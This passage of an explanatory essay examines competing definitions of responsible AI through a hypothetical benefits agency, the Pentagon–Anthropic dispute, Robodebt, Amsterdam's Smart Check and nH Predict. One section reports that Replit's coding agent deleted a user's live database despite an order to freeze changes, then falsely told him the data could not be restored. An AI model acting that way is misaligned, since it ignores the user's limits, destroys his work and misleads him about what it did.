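| Process | Staff assessed the risks, but consulted no claimants and made no plan to compensate them | No |
| Answerability | A senior official knows which files the software gets wrong, can switch it off and answers to parliament | Yes |
| Permitted use | The software suspends payments at once, although the law says claimants must have a chance to reply first | No |

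The software company could advertise the test results, and a claimants' group could complain that the agency is breaking the law, without either saying anything false or disputing any fact in the table.

The verdicts can also change without making Marta better off. If parliament repealed the right to reply, automatic suspension would become a permitted use, and she would be worse off. If the agency consulted claimants and set up a compensation fund, it could complete the process and still stop her payment by mistake. The fund would help her later, but she couldn't get back a flat that the landlord had let to somebody else.

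Switching to the flag version would change only some of the verdicts. A caseworker could hear from Marta before stopping her payment, which would satisfy the law, but the agency still wouldn't have consulted anyone or planned any compensation.

A promise by the agency to meet all four standards would be much stronger than a promise to meet any one of them, because meeting one standard couldn't excuse failing another. Good test results, for example, couldn't excuse breaking the law. But under a more permissive law, an agency with proper consultation, an answerable official and excellent software could meet all four standards and still stop Marta's payment before anyone had read her file.

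Reyes-Cruz and colleagues suggest replacing "responsible AI" with phrases such as "AI made responsibly", because the original term can mislead people into thinking the software itself is responsible. Their wording places responsibility on people, but mainly on those who make the software, while Marta's problem is how the agency uses it. The taxpayers and claimants who set the condition should ask the agency for a promise about the decision itself, for example that it will not stop a payment until a caseworker has read the file and asked the household to explain the mismatch.

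## How the US military changed its definition of responsible AI

The company that supplies the agency's software could try to require, in its contract, that a caseworker read the file before any payment stops. The agency might reply that the law allows automatic suspensions and that a supplier should not set benefits policy. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic had a similar argument about surveillance and weapons. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had just changed its definition of responsible AI, and the new definition did not allow for limits set by a supplier.

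### Five principles and 64 lines of effort

In February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI:

- *Responsible*: staff exercise appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI.
- *Equitable*: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- *Traceable*: the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its data and methods.
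- *Reliable*: each system has clearly defined uses, and the department tests whether it is safe and effective for them.
- *Governable*: people can detect unintended behaviour and switch off a system that shows it.

In places, these principles go further than the law. A commander might lawfully use an untested program to sort satellite pictures, but the principle of reliability would require testing it first.

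The department turned the principles into a programme called Responsible AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A 2021 memorandum added six "tenets" for carrying out the programme. The 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway then set out 64 lines of effort, including tools and processes for applying the principles at every stage of a system's life. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer led the work, and the military services and defence agencies had to do most of it. The department already wanted to adopt AI quickly, and it argued in the Pathway that people would adopt AI faster if they trusted it.

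The department's own checks were weak. Its Responsible AI council, where the services were supposed to sort out common problems, stopped meeting in late 2024, before the Trump administration took office, and did not meet again until August 2025. It still has no charter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the GAO report. The GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with them, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, which lacks the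 force of a department instruction. The division that teaches staff about the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

### The memorandum of January 2026

The Department of War (2026) announced its new approach in a strategy memorandum that Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January. Most of the memorandum is about speed. Hegseth wanted soldiers to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

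One paragraph redefines responsible AI, under a heading that includes "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". It requires AI models to be free of ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses" and of usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth gave officials 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity and 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services.

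| Subject | Position in the memorandum |
|---|---|
| Suppliers' limits on lawful uses | Rejected |
| Ideological tuning | Rejected where it interferes with truthful answers |
| Legal limits on military action | Kept |
| Testing and certification | Policies that hold up experiments and fielding are "blockers" to remove |
| The five principles of 2020 | Neither mentioned nor repealed |
| Human judgement over the use of force | Not mentioned |

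The omissions matter because the requirement of objectivity does not replace the old principle on bias. A model could answer every factual question in a benchmark truthfully and still mistake farm vehicles for military ones more often in one region than in another. The 2020 principle covers this kind of unintended bias, even though it is not ideological tuning. A benchmark also cannot check an evaluative output, such as the label "threatening" for a convoy, against an objectively true answer.

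The five principles seem to have survived, since the GAO still described Responsible AI in October as the department's way of applying them. But their position is weaker. Hegseth ordered officials to align all existing AI guidance with the memorandum, and created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The principles are department policy, so the board could plausibly waive them.

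The earlier programme drew mainly on the first three of the four meanings of responsible AI: qualities of the system, a process, and people's accountability. The January paragraph keeps one quality, objectivity, and otherwise defines responsible AI by which uses are permitted.

### NSPM-11 and the weapons directive

On 5 June President Trump set a similar policy for the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden administration memorandum. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promises soldiers and intelligence staff advanced AI systems "while ensuring their responsible use".

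NSPM-11 makes commanders and heads of agencies accountable for keeping AI use within the Constitution and the laws on privacy and civil liberties. It doesn't specify what they must understand about a system before they can fairly be held accountable for it, a question that follows from the theory of meaningful human control.

Trump required AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action. A system could meet this requirement by acting first and letting a person correct it afterwards. That works for a mistaken supply order, but not for a missile strike, which can't be undone. NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate these policies,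 though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

The memorandum forbids agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the memorandum's assurances about constitutional rights and privacy "lip service". The ban restates a duty that agencies already had, so it doesn't address the concern that existing law permits too much surveillance.

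Trump also gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 version covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person does not have to approve each shot. A ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles may comply, because people decided beforehand when and where to switch it on. The directive also requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the 2020 principles, which gives those principles more force than a memo could.

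The update was due by 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department has issued it. Trump instructed that it respect the chain of command and operational authorities, but he didn't specify whether to keep the phrase about human judgement. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the revision could radically change the American approach to AI in war. Tan argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) that a more modest update would be enough, but noted that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

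Meanwhile, the department is preparing to use more autonomous systems. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn. Two months later, its planners received near-term deadlines, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, Anthropic's terms let them use it for tasks such as analysing foreign intelligence and carrying out offensive cyber operations. The terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could neither see how the department used the model nor stop it from breaking the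 terms.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to agree. If it refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk, meaning a danger to national security, or might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

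Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The department issued formal supply-chain-risk notices in early March.

### What each side could reasonably claim

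The government bases its case on democracy, because voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but the public has no say in who runs a software company. If every supplier added its own rules, the military's options in a war would depend on whose model it had bought. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said in a court declaration that the company had offered to consider exceptions to its two limits, but that the department would have to call the company in real time to get one. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank that supports the government's position, Thayer (2026) argued that the military faces "operational uncertainty" when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

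The company and the department could also interpret the terms differently. Suppose a soldier picks out a tank, and a drone follows it behind a hill, loses track of it, and attacks the tank it finds there. The company might call that autonomous warfare, while the department might say the soldier had chosen the target.

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It said it knew from training and testing Claude that the model was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Unlike the argument that killing by machine violates the victim's dignity, this objection would no longer apply if a later model were reliable enough.

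The objection to mass surveillance gets stronger as models improve. Amodei argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, if officials may lawfully obtain people's purchase records and public posts, most people are protected only because staff don't have time to read them all. A model that could read them all would remove that protection without any change in the law.

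Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic's strongest argument is that a company may refuse to supply a product for uses it considers unsafe or wrong, as long as it makes its terms clear in advance.

According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, removing Anthropic's limits would have changed little for the military in the short run. The dispute was mainly about who would decide how Claude could be used if the Pentagon's intentions changed.

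### Two courts and two labels

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had labelled it a supply-chain risk under two statutes, as the company explained in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

In California, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticising the government's views on AI, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond before acting. She also found that the label did not meet the requirements of its own statute, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The government had backed away from its main argument, that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company.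 Lin doubted that officials really feared sabotage, partly because Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, after the designation, to say that they were "very close" to a deal.

On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the government on the other label, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility and that Hegseth had stayed within the limits set by the statute and the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the majority found "ample support" for the government's position. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao had suggested that the model's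 unpredictability and the government's distrust of its maker might be enough to justify the label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute behind the label | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling on the label | Unlawful | Lawful |
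| Ruling on the Constitution | The government broke the First and Fifth Amendments | Hegseth stayed within constitutional limits |
| Wider measures | Hegseth had no power to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic | The case concerned only the label |

Both results can stand because the labels are legally separate, although the judges disagreed about how far to defer to the government on national security. The department can keep excluding Claude under the 2018 act. The California ruling doesn't oblige it to buy from Anthropic or accept the company's terms, and Lin noted that it can choose its suppliers. Neither case was about whether Claude is fit to control weapons, or whether the two uses that Anthropic refused would be responsible.

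On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials from both parties' administrations supported the request. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports their warning that no other court can revisit the decision, because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive jurisdiction over these designations. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

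### Limits beyond the law

Under a contract that allows "any lawful use", military officials can still reject a lawful use as too risky or wrong, but the supplier can't make that decision for them. Someone could therefore support such a contract and still believe that responsible use takes more than obeying the law, provided the military sets further limits itself.

Beyond the law, the department's limits are the 2020 principles and Directive 3000.09, and officials can rewrite or waive both without asking Congress. The January memorandum removed suppliers' limits and did nothing to protect the department's own. If the department's limits lapse, only the law will remain, and lawyers can't determine from statutes whether an AI system is ready to select targets.

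Supporters of the January policy can reply that limits beyond the law always reflect somebody's preferences, and that the public has better control over officials than over companies. This is a good reason to keep suppliers out of operational decisions. David Estlund's question to experts, "what makes you boss?", applies to Anthropic too. The department has reason to listen to Anthropic because the company knows how Claude fails, but that knowledge doesn't oblige the department to obey. If officers had to phone the company for permission during an operation, Anthropic would be claiming authority that its expertise can't justify.

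Declining to supply a product differs from a veto because the department can go elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. But a refusal would work much like a veto if only one company could supply what the military needed, or if all the leading companies imposed the same terms. The consequences for the company also matter. Losing one contract is an ordinary consequence of acting on principle, but a company that could lose every customer with military business is hardly free to refuse.

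Contracts are a poor way to settle these questions because the Americans whom the government might watch and the people whom an autonomous weapon might attack are not parties to them. Congress could instead restrict mass surveillance with AI, or require a specified degree of human judgement before a weapon attacks people. These limits would bind the department whichever model it bought, and a supplier could agree to "any lawful use" without agreeing to the uses that Anthropic refused.

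## Where responsible AI fails in practice

A legal limit on automated decisions protects people only if officials follow it. When the Australian government began sending automated debt notices in 2015, it calculated benefits using a different method from the one already set out in law.

### Robodebt

The scheme, known as Robodebt, was meant to recover overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year from people who had under-declared their earnings. By the time it ended in November 2019, the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging". Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the software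 took earnings from tax records covering a longer period, often a year, and spread them evenly across the fortnights.

To see how this creates a debt, suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. Tom earns nothing for half the year and correctly claims the full amount. He then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. He earns 13 × $2,000 = $26,000 for the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

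| The 13 fortnights when Tom claimed | True figures | Figures after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $600 | $600 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $200) = $200 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $600 | $600 |
| Apparent overpayment in total | $0 | 13 × $400 = $5,200 |

Tom owes nothing, but he gets a bill for $5,200. The software's arithmetic is correct, but the debt is false because the calculation assumes he earned the same amount every fortnight. That assumption holds for someone in a steady job but not for most people who move on and off benefits. An expert who wrote a report for the inquiry pointed out in The Conversation that it fails for students in particular, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

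Averaging can also err in the claimant's favour. Someone who earns nothing one fortnight and $400 the next is due $600 and then $500, but averaging their earnings to $200 a fortnight makes the payment $600 both times. The people running a scheme designed to recover money have no reason to act on that result.

Robodebt automated all four stages of the decision, from matching the records to sending the notice. Staff had previously asked employers for payroll details when the figures disagreed, but under Robodebt the person accused of owing money had to find payslips that could be several years old. People who couldn't find them often paid. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each.

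Many people had the power to overrule the software. Some members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals set debts aside, but the department neither challenged those rulings in court nor changed its method. The New Daily reports evidence that officials ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) notes that the inquiry also criticised two watchdogs, the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner. The scheme ended only after a case reached the Federal Court in 2019.

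Australia published its voluntary AI ethics principles in November 2019, as Robodebt was ending, so for most of the scheme's life the only standard in force was the law. Defining responsible AI as legally permitted use would have ruled the scheme out from its first day. But according to Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the inquiry found that the scheme was known from the start to conflict with social security law. Officials who disregarded a statute would probably have disregarded voluntary principles too. Testing the software's accuracy on a few hundred old files might have done more, because the resulting figure would have been hard to explain away.

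Robodebt was also not AI in the usual sense. It learned nothing from data, and its central rule, dividing annual income by 26, was easy to understand. An agency that checks only machine learning systems would not have checked it, and the EU AI Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Canada's directive is better designed in this respect because it is based on how an automated decision can affect someone. The case is also awkward for critics of predictive optimization, who recommend simple rules that people can understand and dispute. Robodebt's rule was simple, but it still did great harm because nobody with power over it had to listen to objections.

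### Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to use AI responsibly after biased algorithms had harmed innocent benefit claimants in the Netherlands. Trouw's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI* describes a city determined to avoid secrecy, bias and false accusations of fraud. The city's model, Smart Check, scored new applications for welfare. Lighthouse Reports, which examined the code and data, explains that the model was built to replicate the first screening, in which staff normally check applications for mistakes and pass the worrying ones to an investigator. An investigator still looked into each case the model flagged, so Smart Check resembled the flag version of the software at Marta's agency.

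Amsterdam's welfare AI had extensive safeguards. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethics guide. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) reports that the developers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The developers gave it 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out nationality, gender and age.

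The first version still wrongly flagged migrants and men more often than other applicants. The developers changed how much weight each old case carried in training, and the bias largely disappeared in their tests. But when the city piloted the model on real applications in 2023, the model was biased in the opposite direction, against Dutch nationals and women. It was also no better than caseworkers at picking out the applications that deserved investigation, and the city abandoned it.

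Reweighting can only balance a model on the cases the developers have. If new applicants differ from old ones, the correction may be too large or too small, and nobody finds out until the model is used on real applications. The pilot was therefore the most valuable safeguard, and it worked because the city compared the model with its own staff and was willing to act on the result. Here, defining responsible AI as a quality of the system did lead the city to stop the project before the software became routine, but only after the city had used it on real people.

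Some critics wanted the city to stop earlier. A council representing benefit recipients had objected to the project, and the digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart thought it threatened recipients' rights in a way that "no amount of technical tweaking could fix", in the words of the investigation republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Paul de Koning, who worked on Smart Check for the city, saw it as progress towards a fairer and more transparent system. The pilot didn't settle their disagreement. Amsterdam would have kept an accurate and unbiased model, and De Zwart would still have opposed it. A promise of appeal wouldn't have won over many recipients either. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports research in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in welfare AI only slightly.

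### nH Predict

In the best-known American case, the two sides disagree about whether software made the coverage decisions. Many older Americans get Medicare, the federal health insurance, through private "Medicare Advantage" plans. After a hospital stay, some go to a nursing facility to recover, and the plan pays only while they need skilled care every day. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages this care with a tool called nH Predict, which compares a patient with a database of earlier patients and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will stay in the facility.

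Gene Lokken, 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). His estate and other patients sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors to cut off care.

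The company denies it. In *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says that about 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and similar professionals) may approve care but may not deny it. When they can't tell whether a patient meets Medicare's criteria, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians, who, the company says, decide without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan the patient's discharge and to help choose when to review whether the stay should continue.

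Even on this account, the prediction has some influence. Coverage can end at a review, so a tool that helps set the review date helps determine when a patient is at risk of losing coverage. The estimate also reflects how long similar patients stayed rather than how long they needed to stay, and some of them may have left because their insurer stopped paying.

Staff may have had strong reasons to follow the estimate. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*, the health news site STAT reported that internal documents showed a target of keeping stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, a coordinator could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's. Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, writes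 that staff who missed the target risked discipline.

The most widely repeated figure, nH Predict's "90% error rate", is based only on denials that patients appealed. Potter explains that it comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of those denials were overturned and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Of 10,000 patients refused care, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong. Patients with the strongest cases may be the most likely to appeal, which would make 90% far too high for the whole group, but surely many frail patients with good cases never appeal.

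*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, provides better evidence of a problem. As the court later summarised it, the company's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it brought in naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because naviHealth, the new management company, arrived along with nH Predict, the new tool, either could have caused the increase.

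The litigation has moved slowly. At the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, Judge John Tunheim's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived because the plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court's *Order* (2026), issued by a magistrate judge on 9 March, required the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors, and how the company paid and assessed staff who recommended care. The order did not require the company to disclose the source code, and it left open whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

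By September 2026 no court had found that the software denied anyone care, and the parties were still preparing for expert evidence. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group again denies the central allegations and notes that the court has not certified the case as a class action.

One of the patients' arguments bears on whether Marta is owed a human decision. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) argues that members paid for insurance in which people would review their claims, and overpaid if software did it. On that theory, a customer who doesn't get a human decision has lost money even if the software was right.

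UnitedHealth could satisfy several definitions of responsible AI on paper. It has an internal AI Review Board, licensed physicians who answer for each denial, and plan documents that restrict who may decide. If the allegations are true, none of this protected Lokken. The definitions would also have had to require the company to show how often its staff let a patient stay well past the predicted date, and what happened to the staff who did. The magistrate's order may bring out some of that evidence, including the board's records on nH Predict, but it came more than six years after naviHealth started this work for the insurer.

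### An agent with the keys

Robodebt's officials had years to intervene, but people may have only a few seconds to stop an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He wrote on X that the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent's messages then wrongly stated that he couldn't restore the data. He recovered it with an ordinary rollback.

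Nobody had delegated the decision to delete anything, but the agent's access allowed it to delete the database, and the freeze was only a sentence in its instructions. Every stage was automated, and Lemkin could overrule the agent only after it had acted. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

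That remedy narrows the agent's permissions, as researchers on delegation recommend. Permitted use is the closest of the four meanings of responsible AI to this remedy, provided that the system enforces the permission rather than just receiving it as text. Answerability came quickly, as Masad apologised publicly within days, but his apology would have been of little use to Lemkin if the rollback had failed.

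### Risks that companies know about

Four cases can't show how common such failures are. The 2026 edition of Stanford University's yearly AI Index counted 362 AI incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. This rise doesn't show whether a typical system became more dangerous, because people used far more AI in 2025 and the count depends heavily on what journalists report. The count also misses failures that don't make the news. In the early months of Robodebt, for example, thousands of people privately wondered whether they owed the money, but a database of news stories would have had little to record.

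Companies often know about the risks. The index's 2025 edition reported a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 64% of respondents named inaccuracy as a concern, 63% regulatory compliance and 60% cybersecurity. Some organisations that recognised a risk were not taking active steps against it. Answers like these can overstate a company's efforts, because "taking steps" may mean anything from circulating a memo to rebuilding a product.

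*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) helps explain the gap between knowing and acting. Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around launching products. Managers rewarded what they could measure, and ethical problems are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships these workers depended on, so raising a concern became a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised groups.

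Ordinary engineers face a similar difficulty. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns at work. Most could notice a problem without help but lacked the power to do anything about it, and even relatively senior engineers often couldn't get a concern resolved. Both studies rely on what employees said about their employers, and people with grievances may be readier to talk. Still, their accounts fit what happened in Canberra, where officials carried on despite having the legal advice.

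### Are the principles only publicity?

Critics conclude that principles for responsible AI mainly serve to improve a company's image and keep regulators away. Google, for example, published AI principles in 2018 that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons, then dropped the pledge in February 2025. Outsiders can place little trust in a pledge that a company can drop when keeping it hurts business.

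But organisations have also limited or abandoned some uses of AI. After staff protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, Google wrote those principles and let the contract lapse. In 2022 Microsoft withdrew features that claimed to infer people's emotions from their faces, after a review under its Responsible AI Standard. Anthropic kept its two restrictions on military use even though doing so cost it government business. Amsterdam gave up a system it had worked on for years.

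The public record could overstate or understate how often principles change decisions. Companies have every reason to advertise a product they cancelled on principle, while a project that a reviewer stopped at the planning stage leaves no public trace. The known cases rule out the claim that principles never change anything, but not the weaker claim that they work only when the people in charge want them to. Google's managers could drop their pledge without asking anyone, and Australian ministers and officials could ignore even a statute for four years, until a court case forced them to stop.

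Robodebt was harder to stop because it began as a budget measure, so an official who called it unlawful was also threatening the savings that ministers had announced. Amsterdam's officials had less to lose, because they never had to choose between fairness and a system that worked. A biased model that saved a great deal of money would be harder to give up, and the interviews with ethics staff give little reason for optimism about such a case.

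Marta's agency could prepare for that choice before it knows how much its software will save. It could publish a rule that suspensions will stop if, say, more than 1 in 200 turns out to be wrong, or if one group of claimants suffers twice as many mistakes as another. An outside auditor would count the mistakes in a random sample of suspensions rather than rely on appeals, since most families never appeal. The power to switch off the software should belong to someone whose budget doesn't depend on the money it recovers.
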